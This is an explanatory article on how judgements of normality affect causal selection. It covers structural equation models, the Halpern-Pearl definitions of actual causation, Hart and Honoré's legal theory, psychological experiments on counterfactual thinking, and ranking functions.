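# Normality and ranking functions in causal reasoning: how judgements of what is normal affect which events count as causes

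## Causes, background conditions and causal models

When someone strikes a match and a fire starts, people say that the match caused the fire, and hardly anyone says that the oxygen in the air did. Yet the fire would not have started if either had been missing. Why do people call only the match the cause?

A common way to distinguish causes from background conditions appeals to normality. On this view, people call a burning match the cause of a fire because it departs from the usual state of things, and treat oxygen as background because it is always in the air. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a version of this idea in 1959. Psychologists have since tested it in experiments, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to include it in formal theories of causation. Critics reply that the idea describes how people talk or assign blame, and has no place in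 an account of what causes what.

The causal judgements discussed here are about particular events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives two examples that show the distinction. "The drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine, whereas "drowsy driving causes crashes" is about driving in general. Philosophers call the relation between a particular cause and its effect actual causation, or token causation.

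### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. Such structural equations are older than the debate about normality. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, trace them to the work of Sewall Wright in the 1920s and credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the framework now in use. (Joseph Halpern is a computer scientist, Christopher Hitchcock a philosopher.)

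The standard example is a forest fire that lightning or an arsonist's match could start. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let M be 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if not, and let F be 1 if the forest burns and 0 if not. In the disjunctive structure, either one alone is enough to start the fire, so F = max(L, M), the larger of the two values. In the conjunctive structure, the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, so F = min(L, M), the smaller of the two values.

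| L (lightning) | M (match) | F = max(L, M), either is enough | F = min(L, M), the fire needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The equals sign in a structural equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Setting L and M determines F, but if the forest catches fire in some other way, it does not follow that lightning struck or that anyone dropped a match.

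The weather behind the lightning and the arsonist's state of mind lie outside this model. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) represent both with one additional variable whose value is a pair of numbers, the first for whether conditions produce lightning and the second for whether they produce a dropped match. A setting of these outside factors is called a context. If the equations contain no loops, each context has exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the variables in order. In the context (1, 1), there is lightning, a dropped match and a fire under either of the two equations.

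The model also needs interventions to determine what would have happened otherwise. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave every other equation unchanged. If we set M to 0 in the context (1, 1), the lightning still strikes, because the equation for L is the same. In the disjunctive model, F is then max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest still burns, but in the conjunctive model, F is min(1, 0) = 0 and it does not. The intervention can be hypothetical, so nobody has to actually stop the arsonist. Any independent process that overrides a variable's usual causes counts as an intervention.

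Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, given below, relies on a causal model. They answer the worry that this is circular by saying that they are not trying to reduce causation to something non-causal. They use general causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires, to settle questions about single events. The equation F = max(L, M) is the same whether or not the forest ever burned, so by itself it cannot identify what started a given fire. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice of variables is partly up to the modeller, but once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. This matters for the later disputes.

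### The but-for test

The simplest way to use a model to judge whether an event caused an outcome is to remove the event and see whether the outcome disappears. David Hume expressed this idea in 1748 as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call it the but-for test, and Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. In a causal model, an event passes the test if both it and the outcome happened, and the outcome would not happen under some intervention that changes the value of the event's variable.

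The but-for test works well enough in the conjunctive model of the forest fire. There would have been no fire if either the lightning or the match had been absent, so both are causes. The test fails in the disjunctive model, where either event alone would have burned the forest. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so the test counts neither as a cause, although both happened and each was enough to start it.

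In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) avoided some failures of the test by counting one event as a cause of another whenever a chain of events led from the first to the second, each depending on the one before. This does not help with the forest-fire model, which has no intermediate events from which to build a chain.

A second kind of failure makes the but-for test harder to repair. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle. An adequate definition should therefore count both the lightning and the match as causes of the fire in the disjunctive case, and Suzy's throw but not Billy's as a cause of the bottle shattering.

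### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea of dependence but allow the test to run under altered circumstances. The fire does depend on the lightning in a situation where the arsonist drops no match. The difficulty lies in limiting the alterations, since with a free hand one could make almost anything a cause. Their definition has three clauses, and it always applies relative to a model and a context. An event, or several events taken together, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

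- AC1. The event and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2. It is possible to divide the variables inside the model into two groups, one containing the candidate cause and the path by which it influences the outcome, the other containing the variables off to the side, and to choose a different value for the candidate and suitable values for the side variables, so that two conditions hold.
  - (a) Necessity: with the candidate changed and the side variables at their chosen values, the outcome does not happen.
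  - (b) Sufficiency: with the candidate left as it actually was, the outcome still happens if one moves all, some or none of the side variables to their chosen values, and it still happens if one also holds any of the variables on the path at their actual values.
- AC3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together qualify as a cause of the fire. The necessity condition is the but-for test, except that it allows changes to the surrounding circumstances. The sufficiency condition limits these to changes that would not prevent the outcome by themselves.

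In the disjunctive fire with context (1, 1), the lightning is a cause of the fire. AC1 holds because lightning struck and the forest burned. For AC2, we put L and F on the path, leave M off it and set M to 0. If L is also set to 0, F = max(0, 0) = 0, so necessity holds. If L is set back to 1, F is 1 whether M is 0 or its actual value of 1, and holding F at its actual value changes nothing, so sufficiency holds too. AC3 holds because the candidate cause is a single event with no parts to remove. The match is also a cause, since L and M play the same role in the equation.

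The bottle example shows why the definition needs the sufficiency condition. The model has to include variables for whose rock hits, with Billy's rock hitting only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. Suppose we test whether Billy's throw was a cause by setting Suzy's throw to 0. The necessity condition holds because the bottle stays whole if Billy does not throw either. But the sufficiency condition requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0. Neither rock then hits the bottle, so Billy's throw fails this condition. Suzy's throw meets both conditions when we set Billy's throw to 0.

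The words "all, some or none" are also needed. The 2001 version of the definition tested sufficiency only with all the side variables moved at once, and Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that it got wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because of the contingency in which B shoots and C does not. The 2005 version also requires the prisoner to die when only C's action is changed. But if C does not shoot and B still does not, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is not a cause.

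The work on normality starts from the 2005 version, which Halpern and Pearl labelled preliminary. Their final version also lets the modeller dismiss some contingencies as too far-fetched, but Halpern later complained that it is not always clear what makes a contingency unreasonable. In 2008 he proposed dropping that allowance and adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are. His paper with Hitchcock on graded causation also adds normality to the 2005 clauses.

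Halpern changed the definition again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which allows side variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that rule, the lightning and the match are together the cause of the disjunctive fire, and each is part of that cause but not a cause by itself. Researchers have not settled on one version. *Counterfactual Spaces* (January 2026) still describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as the most influential account of actual causation, and sets out four rival forms of AC2. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) starts from the modified version, which it interprets as saying that a cause is a but-for cause given some further fact. Halpern doubts that any theorem could show that one definition is right, but proves that every single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under the 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions.

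### The match and the oxygen

That result determines how the definitions treat the original puzzle. Let M now stand for striking the match, O for the presence of oxygen and F for the fire. The fire needs both, so F = min(M, O), and in the actual context all three variables are 1. Setting either M or O to 0 while leaving the other at 1 makes F equal 0, so both events pass the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock accordingly find that the 2005 definition counts both as actual causes.

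A cause's witness world is the altered situation that shows the outcome depends on that cause. For the match, it is a world with oxygen but no struck match and no fire. For the oxygen, it is a world where someone strikes a match in air without oxygen and nothing burns. The two causes are formally symmetric, because swapping M and O leaves the equation unchanged. Something other than the equation must therefore lead people to pick the match as the cause.

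A modeller could separate causes from background conditions by choosing which variables to include. Halpern and Pearl point out that only variables inside the model can be causes, so a modeller who leaves oxygen out, or puts it among the outside factors, will never find that oxygen caused a fire. They suggest that someone analysing fires on Mount Everest might well include oxygen, and then it might well be a cause. People often do choose variables in this way, but the modeller still needs a reason to leave out oxygen and keep the match. The obvious reason is that one can normally take oxygen for granted.

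### Which events are causes, and which ones people select

The question of which events are causes of the fire at all is easy to confuse with the question of which of those causes people single out as "the" cause, or rate as more of a cause than the rest. Answering the second question is called causal selection.

Lewis did not try to explain how people single out some of an event's causes over others. He wrote that they may pick the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or simply those they want to talk about. He called these "principles of invidious discrimination" and turned to what he regarded as the prior question of what it is to be one of the causes. John Stuart Mill had taken a stricter view in the nineteenth century. He held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that, philosophically speaking, nobody has a right to call one of them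 alone the cause.

This attitude has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with scientists from Venus, where the atmosphere has no oxygen, who might find it natural to cite oxygen as a cause of the fire. Their expectations would differ from ours, but neither group would be objectively mistaken. Similarly, when asked about a serious car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock, who adapt the example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, think each answer reasonable. The experts can give these different answers while agreeing on every fact about how the crash depended on the road, the drink and the break-up.

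Halpern and Hitchcock agree with Lewis that there is an objective structure of dependence and that practical interests affect selection, but they disagree with him about where actual causation belongs. Lewis places it in the objective structure. Halpern and Hitchcock treat only the equations as objective and let normality help determine what counts as an actual cause. They anticipate the objection that this makes causation subjective and value-laden, since people disagree about what is normal and some norms are moral. They reply that actual causation is a specialised notion, which people use after the event to attribute responsibility for an outcome, and that it is the wrong place to look for objectivity. The law already makes a similar distinction. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that lawyers would ordinarily class oxygen as a condition of a forest fire and the lightning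 as a cause.

### What "normal" means

The word covers several things, and a theory that appeals to normality has to be clear about which it means.

Statistical normality is how common or expected something is. In an example from Halpern where no one breaks a rule, a man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day, in unusually bad traffic, he arrives at 6:10. People will attribute his lateness to the traffic rather than to his leaving at 5:30, even though he would have been on time had he left at 5:20.

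Something is prescriptively normal to the extent that it conforms to a rule or standard. The rule may be a law or a moral rule, like the rule against lying. It may also be just a company policy that employees who stay at home need a doctor's note. Halpern and Hitchcock also include standards of proper functioning. A car engine that stalls fails to work as engines are supposed to, even though it isn't morally at fault.

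A default is what people assume when they know nothing further. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, and will drop that assumption when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Some philosophers take a system's default to be how it behaves when nothing disturbs it. In Newton's physics, for example, an undisturbed moving body keeps the same speed and direction.

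These senses can conflict. Where most drivers exceed the speed limit, speeding is statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal. In practice, though, the senses are hard to separate. The default that birds fly is useful largely because most birds do fly, and Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people, who are often poor at statistical reasoning, use how others ought to behave to predict how they will behave. People also infer what everyone should do from what most people do. Less than a century ago, for example, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands. This overlap complicates experiments, since telling people that an act is forbidden may also lead them to think it rare.

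The example of the match and the oxygen does not separate the senses of "normal" very well. Oxygen is common, people assume it is there, and no rule forbids it, while an arsonist's match is both unusual and illegal. But striking a match to light a candle breaks no rule, and it is still natural to say that the match, not the oxygen, lit the candle. So a broken rule cannot be the only thing that leads people to pick out a cause.

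## Causes as departures from the normal course of events

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that people ordinarily think of a cause as something that interferes with a course of events that would otherwise have continued as usual. On their account, abnormal conditions and voluntary human acts both interfere in this way, so the match counts as a cause even when striking it breaks no rule. They treated anything else that the outcome needed as a mere condition.

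### Two marks of a cause

Judges often say that they decide questions of causation by common sense. In a 1942 British case, Lord Wright said that the law should understand causation as "the man in the street" does, not as a scientist or a metaphysician would. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, explains that courts mostly appeal to common sense after the defendant's conduct has passed the but-for test, when they must decide whether some other event relieves the defendant of liability. Hart and Honoré wanted to find the principles behind these appeals.

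Hart and Honoré called a condition abnormal if it is not part of "the usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) illustrates the idea with a car that crashes because its brakes fail. The crash also required a running engine, but engines run on every safe journey too. Hart and Honoré reasoned that a factor present both in disasters and in normal functioning cannot explain a disaster, whereas an abnormal factor makes the difference between the accident and things going on as usual. Omissions can be causes for the same reason, as when someone causes an accident by driving in the dark without the lights that would normally be on.

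Hart and Honoré held that if someone deliberately brings about an outcome, the act is its cause even if the act is not unusual and anyone could have predicted it. *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray, 1986) gives the example of someone who knows a hurricane is coming and weakens the bracing of a neighbour's roof. When the roof collapses, the weakened bracing is an abnormal condition closer in time to the collapse than the tampering, but people look past it to the person who tampered with it. They generally do not look further back, to whatever made the person want to do it.

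A later act or event can also displace an earlier one as the cause. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are about to die out, B deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down. B's act, not A's, caused the forest fire, although there would have been no fire without the cigarette. Similarly, if A knocks B down and a falling tree then kills B, A caused the bruises but not the death. Yet leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its loss when a thief takes it, because thieves commonly exploit that opportunity. Halpern and Hitchcock later formalized the treatment of such intervening acts.

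Hart and Honoré distinguished causing harm from being responsible for it. Under a New York rule they discuss, a person whose negligent fire spreads down a row of houses is liable only for the first neighbouring house. They thought the law could limit responsibility in this way for reasons of policy, but could not change the fact that the fire caused the rest of the damage.

Many legal scholars reject the approach. Jane Stapleton, a leading critic, calls judicial common sense "an empty slogan" and holds that courts are really applying legal policy. Critics also complain that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary English. Summers accepts this complaint but replies that the critics offered only their own intuitions, and that later psychology experiments support both marks.

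### How normality depends on the inquirer

What is normal varies from place to place. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire, but if a fire breaks out in a laboratory that takes precautions to exclude oxygen, people may well say that oxygen caused it.

What counts as normal can also differ between two people considering the same event. In Hart and Honoré's best-known example, a famine follows a drought in India. A peasant may call the drought the cause, while the World Food Authority blames the government for not building up reserves. The peasant is used to a government that stores no food, so the lack of rain stands out. The Authority compares India with countries that keep reserves, and expects drought from time to time.

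This is probably the best argument for the abnormality view. Like the experts on the car crash, the peasant and the Authority can agree about everything the outcome depended on, but they still name different causes because they take different things as normal.

Dray points out that there may be no neutral way to choose the standard of comparison. The Authority judges the government by what governments generally do, or even by what they ought to do, and so holds it to a higher moral standard than the peasant does. Dray finds the same pattern in a dispute about what caused the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler's pre-war policies were normal for a country that was potentially the greatest power in Europe, and said the war happened because other powers failed either to keep Germany weak or to accommodate it. Hugh Trevor-Roper judged the same policies by the standards of the years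 after the Treaty of Versailles and found them abnormal. Dray thinks these judgements expressed different values, cynicism in Taylor's case and idealism in Trevor-Roper's.

The second mark also depends on values. An act is not fully voluntary if someone coerced the agent, and deciding whether a threat amounts to coercion requires judging how much the threatened interests matter. As Dray notes, a drawn gun is more likely to excuse an act than the prospect of a frown.

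### Norm theory

Hart and Honoré did not say how people arrive at a standard of comparison. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argued that people often form the standard after the event, rather than comparing the event with expectations they already held. The event brings to mind alternatives to itself, some from memory and some constructed on the spot. It seems abnormal if alternatives come to mind easily, and normal if it mainly evokes events that resemble it.

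One example is Marty, who loved his aunt and tends to show his emotions, but does not cry at her funeral. An observer may find this surprising even if Marty rarely cries and no one else there is crying. It is enough that the observer can easily imagine him crying, even without having predicted it or remembering any similar occasion.

In the theory, each possible value of a feature has a degree of availability, which is how strongly the evoked alternatives bring it to mind. The normality of a value is its availability divided by that of the most available value, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a man's regular route home has an availability of 8 and a scenic route has an availability of 2, the regular route has a normality of 1 and the scenic route has a normality of 0.25.

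Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so the scenic route can become more normal without the regular one becoming less so. Kahneman and Miller also suggest that "one or the other" should be exactly as normal as the more normal option, whereas the probabilities of two exclusive options add together. Ranking functions, the subject of the next section, follow a rule similar to Kahneman and Miller's.

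Kahneman and Miller apply the theory to causes through "why" questions. Asking why something happened usually implies that something else would have been more normal. A suitable answer must then cite something that "could easily have been otherwise", so it cannot cite a default. But a cause does not have to be rare. Kahneman and Miller observe that people explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female, although such drivers are common. They suggest that people do this because they think of the default driver as a middle-aged man.

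The theory also accounts for another of Hart and Honoré's examples. A man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Kahneman and Miller suggest that the wife remembers many days when her husband had the ulcer but felt well, so she looks for what was different about today. The doctor, who has not seen him on those days, compares him with other patients.

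### The car-crash study

The main evidence that exceptional features are easier to imagine being different comes from *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981 report; 1982 book chapter). Students at the University of British Columbia read about Mr Jones, who stopped at an amber light on his way home from work. When the light changed and he drove on, a truck driven by a teenage boy under the influence of drugs charged into the intersection and killed him.

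The story had two versions. In the route version, Mr Jones left the office at his regular time but drove along the shore to enjoy the view. In the time version, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. The students completed the thought "If only..." as his family and friends might have done. Kahneman and Tversky tallied the first change each student made to the story.

| What the student changed | Route version (unusual route) | Time version (unusual time) |
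|---|---|---|
| Mr Jones's route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
| When he left the office | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| His stopping at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The boy's being there | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

The percentages are shares of the 65 and 62 responses in the two columns. The report gives slightly different group sizes, 62 and 61. Of the 59 students who changed either the route or the time, 49 (83%) replaced the unusual value with the usual one. Kahneman and Tversky liken replacing an exception with the norm to going downhill in cross-country skiing, which is easier than climbing back up.

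No student wrote that Mr Jones would have been safe if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, even though the arrival of both vehicles at the same moment was an extraordinary coincidence. If people imagined accidents away by removing whatever had been least likely beforehand, the students should have changed the timing first. The normality that guides these thoughts therefore cannot simply be prior probability.

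*The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a related effect. Its two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, replicated the classic finding that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows exceptional rather than routine behaviour.

### From "easier to undo" to "the cause"

The car-crash study asked what a grieving family would wish had been different, not what caused the crash, and the two questions can have different answers. Kahneman and Tversky describe the boy's behaviour as the event people naturally view as the cause, but only 31 of the 127 responses (24%) removed him from the scene. In the route version, half the students changed the drive along the shore, but it would be odd to say that the drive, rather than the drugged boy, caused the death.

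Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to people's tendency to alter whatever they are focusing on. They tested this with a longer version in which the boy grabs the car keys after a quarrel with his father. Among students who took the role of the boy's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, compared with 28% of those who took the role of Mr Jones's relatives. The events leading to the crash were the same for both groups.

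Actions that are easier to undo in imagination also do not always attract more blame. Kahneman and Miller describe two men who each give a lift to a hitch-hiker and get robbed. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers, and Mr Smith often does. Of 138 respondents, 88% expected Mr Jones to feel more regret, but 77% thought that other people would criticise Mr Smith more severely.

*Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability* (Mandel and Lehman, 1996) presents the most direct challenge. Across three studies using short scenarios, Mandel and Lehman found that people's "if only" thoughts mainly matched their thoughts about how someone could have prevented the outcome. In the third study, participants read a case in which they could name one event when asked how things might have gone differently and another when asked for the cause. Changing how easy events were to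 undo affected the counterfactual answers but had no reliable effect on the causal ones.

Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, followed this up by instructing people to think about an event in different ways. In the first experiment, 192 students recalled a personal conflict. Some thought about what they or the other person could have done to make it turn out better, and the rest thought about what one of them had actually done to bring it about. They then rated how far the person they had focused on had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it. The type of thinking made no reliable difference to the ratings overall. Among students whose conflict had begun within the past month, those who thought about what had actually happened gave higher ratings than those who imagined alternatives. Two more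 experiments also found no reliable difference.

Mandel's experiments undermine the explanation that people call abnormal events causes simply because it is easy to imagine such events not happening. They do not show that normality is irrelevant to causal judgement, because they compared two ways of thinking about an action, not a normal action with an abnormal one. Mandel also acknowledges earlier experiments in which people gave stronger causal judgements when the outcome was easier to mentally undo, although he suspects that this depended on the particular stories.

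In *When Possibility Informs Reality*, Mandel and Spellman suggest instead that people imagining alternatives look for ways to prevent bad or uncommon outcomes, while people looking for causes look for things that vary together with the outcome. This could explain the match and the oxygen without appealing to undoing, because struck matches and fires tend to occur together, whereas oxygen is present whether or not anything is burning.

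### Causes that are entirely normal

Lipton objects that many causes are neither abnormal nor voluntary acts. For example, the sun warms a rock, and an elderly man dies of pneumonia, as many elderly people do. If someone asks why Jones changed jobs, the answer may be that he wanted more money, which is a normal influence. Lipton admits that people seldom mention such ordinary causes when asked for an explanation. He thinks people leave them out because they assume the questioner already knows about them, not because they deny that these are causes.

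In other cases, an abnormal event is necessary for the outcome but is not a cause. Suppose Smith speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. If he had not been speeding, he would have reached the intersection at a different time and missed the lorry. But people would not say that the earlier speeding caused the accident. Hart and Honoré discussed this case themselves and saw that the speeding is not a cause because it did not make an accident more likely.

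Lipton therefore replaces abnormality with two other conditions. A cause must make the effect significantly more likely, and it must mark a difference between the case where the effect occurred and a contrasting case where it did not. If the plants behind a house thrive and those in front do badly, the steady light at the back explains the difference, even though it is not abnormal. On this view, the peasant and the Food Authority are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India and not countries with reserves.

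Lipton adds that the parsnips would explain the indigestion even if the husband ate them at every meal. This seems doubtful by Lipton's own test. The wife wants to know why her husband has indigestion on some days and not others, and parsnips eaten at every meal would not explain the difference. The ulcer is a better example for Lipton, because it would explain why this man suffers and a man without one does not, even if most people had ulcers.

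Lipton's account of likelihood also relies on normality, although his theory drops the requirement that causes be abnormal. If he held fixed every detail of what happened later, Smith's speeding would raise the probability of the collision from zero to one. He therefore holds fixed everything up to the time of the possible cause, but only those independent later events that people consider normal. He uses this restriction to explain why the blow did not cause the death when a tree fell on the victim afterwards.

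### The view that all causes are equal

Mill and Lewis would say that much of this is about how people talk. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall uses "egalitarian" for the sense of "cause" in which every factor the fire needed counts equally.

People select different causes when the question changes, even though the facts about what the outcome needed stay the same, and this supports the view. Kahneman and Miller describe a study in which Miller asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often cited features of the profession, such as the respect it commands, and the graduates more often cited personal qualities, such as liking people. The difference vanished when Miller asked either why they had chosen nursing over another profession or why they had chosen it when most of their friends had not, so the two groups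 had apparently been answering different questions at first.

Conversation may not fully explain why people pick out unusual events as causes, however. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, note that classic analyses would treat all the events an outcome needed as about equally causal, but that people consistently rate the rarer ones as more causal. They do so even when they know exactly how the outcome depends on each event and are asked only how far they agree that one of them caused it. Such ratings are harder to attribute to politeness or to leaving the obvious unsaid. Still, Kahneman and Miller warn that participants in an experiment face a questioner who already knows the facts, so they have to guess what the questioner would find puzzling. A participant who guesses that the question is about the unusual event may rate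 that event more highly while believing that the others were equally necessary.

### What causal selection is for

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe give another reply to the egalitarians in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They argue that a concept of cause that included every necessary factor would be much less useful. People want to know the causes of an outcome partly so that they can decide what to change. An outcome may depend on a great many factors, and a complete list gives no guidance about which to change. But restoring an abnormal factor to normal is usually sensible, whereas altering a normal one creates a new abnormality. For example, repairing a car's brakes is a better way to prevent crashes than removing its engine.

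Sometimes people cannot control the abnormal factor. Dray says that if a hurricane strikes where none has ever struck before, people will call the hurricane the cause of the damage, not the residents' failure to strengthen their houses. The residents could have done this, but nobody can stop a hurricane. The argument can still hold, since it might be a waste of money for everyone to prepare for a kind of storm that has never occurred there, but only as a claim about what usually makes a good target for intervention.

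The psychologist Tania Lombrozo proposed a different purpose in *Causal-Explanatory Pluralism* (2010). She argued that causal judgements help people find dependences that would also hold in other circumstances, and so are worth remembering for prediction and intervention. Striking a match will start a fire almost anywhere, because there is oxygen almost everywhere, but adding oxygen will start one only in the unusual places where nothing else is missing. Her proposal may also explain why deliberate acts stand out as causes. A determined arsonist whose match goes out will strike another, so the fire would still depend on the arsonist's intention if the circumstances changed in many small ways.

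Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal and Lombrozo's agree about the match but differ about the sun warming the rock. Sunshine is normal, so it is not an obvious thing to correct, and Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal gives no reason to single out normal causes like this one. But sunshine warms rocks almost everywhere, so Lombrozo's proposal allows for such causes, which Lipton uses against Hart and Honoré.

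An egalitarian can accept that selection has either purpose and still deny that it determines which events are causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law describes another use of causal knowledge, which is to state what will happen when certain conditions are present together and so provide recipes and predictions. A recipe for fire that left out oxygen would fail in a vacuum. Hitchcock and his allies can answer that structural equations already supply such recipes, so people can use the word "cause" more selectively. But knowing the equations and which events were abnormal does not settle every question about causes, since Suzy's and Billy's throws may be equally normal even though it was Suzy's rock that broke the bottle.

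## Ranking functions in structural models

Structural equations leave some causal questions open too. Suppose an assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Halpern thinks most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But this case has the same equations as the disjunctive forest fire, where people readily call the match a cause.

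### Same equations, different judgements

Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007) adapts the antidote case from an example Eric Hiddleston published in 2005. Let H be 1 if the assassin holds back the poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Each variable is 0 otherwise. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so S = max(H, B). This equation has the same form as the one for the fire, F = max(L, M), and in both stories all three variables actually have the value 1.

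The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition therefore makes the antidote a cause of survival, by the same steps that make the match a cause of the fire. In the altered circumstances where the assassin adds the poison, the victim lives with the antidote and dies without it. Any other definition of causation that uses only the equations must also treat the two cases alike. Halpern concludes that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". The philosopher Franz Huber calls this the insufficiency thesis in *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2014).

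A second pair of cases has a different structure but raises the same problem. In the first, an assassin poisons the victim's coffee and the victim dies. If the assassin had not poisoned the coffee, a backup would have. Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison, K be 1 if the backup does, and D be 1 if the victim dies. Then K = 1 − A and D = max(A, K). The assassin's poison clearly caused the death, even though the victim would have died anyway.

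In the second case, Assistant puts a harmless antidote in the coffee, and Buddy then adds a poison that the antidote neutralises, so that Assistant will seem to have foiled a murder and to deserve a promotion. Buddy would not have added the poison if the antidote had not already been there. Here A is 1 if Assistant adds the antidote, K is 1 if Buddy leaves the coffee unpoisoned, and D is 1 if the victim survives. The equations are again K = 1 − A and D = max(A, K). Halpern and Hitchcock say that most people, though by no means all, deny that this antidote caused the survival, since the threat existed only because of it.

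### Default and deviant values

Ned Hall and Hitchcock each proposed a solution in 2007. Both assumed that every variable has a default value, which it takes when things go normally, and called its other values deviant. The forest fire and coffee cases have different defaults even though they share an equation. Lightning, a dropped match and a forest fire are all deviant. In the coffee case, the antidote is deviant, but the absence of poison and the victim's survival are defaults.

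Hitchcock used this distinction to decide when to trust the but-for test. He considered the network of variables that connects a possible cause to the outcome. Roughly, a network is self-contained if, with everything outside it left as it actually was, its variables take their default values whenever the variables that feed into them from inside the network do. Hitchcock held that people's causal judgements closely follow the but-for test in a self-contained network.

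In the coffee example, we return the antidote to its default of 0 and leave the assassin's restraint unchanged. The victim still survives, which is the default outcome, so the network is self-contained. The but-for test then implies that the antidote was not a cause. In the forest example, we return the match to 0 and leave the lightning unchanged. The forest still burns, which is deviant, so this network is not self-contained. The but-for test is no longer reliable, and we need a more elaborate definition, which can count the match as a cause.

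An antidote that neutralises real poison gives a third result. Survival does depend on this antidote, but the network is not self-contained, because without the antidote the victim would die. Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence and takes no position on whether it is genuine causation. He suspects that there is no single coherent concept behind people's causal judgements, and that several considerations influence them.

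Halpern objects that a variable may not have a single default value. For example, a doctor normally treats their own patients but not other doctors' patients, so whether it is normal for the doctor to treat Billy depends on who is responsible for Billy. To represent this, Halpern assigns degrees of normality to whole worlds instead of to the values of single variables.

### Ranks of worlds

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1988 to represent how firmly a person believes things and how those beliefs should change. A ranking function, usually written κ (kappa), gives each world a whole number, or infinity for a world ruled out entirely. At least one world must have rank 0. In Spohn's interpretation the number is a degree of disbelief, and in theories of causation it is a degree of abnormality.

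The rank of a statement such as "Tweety can fly" is the rank of the lowest-ranked world in which it is true. The rank of "A or B" is therefore the smaller of the ranks of A and B. A statement and its negation cannot both have ranks above 0, because one of them must be true in any world of rank 0. They can both have rank 0, which represents having no opinion.

Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, give an example in which someone knows nothing about Tweety but doubts that Tweety is a penguin. The person might rank the eight possibilities like this:

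| | Bird, not penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither | Penguin, not bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The rank of "Tweety is a penguin" is 1, the lowest number in the two penguin columns, so the person disbelieves it, but not firmly. The high ranks in the last column represent a much firmer belief that penguins are birds.

Conditional ranks measure how abnormal one thing is given another. The rank of B given A is

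κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

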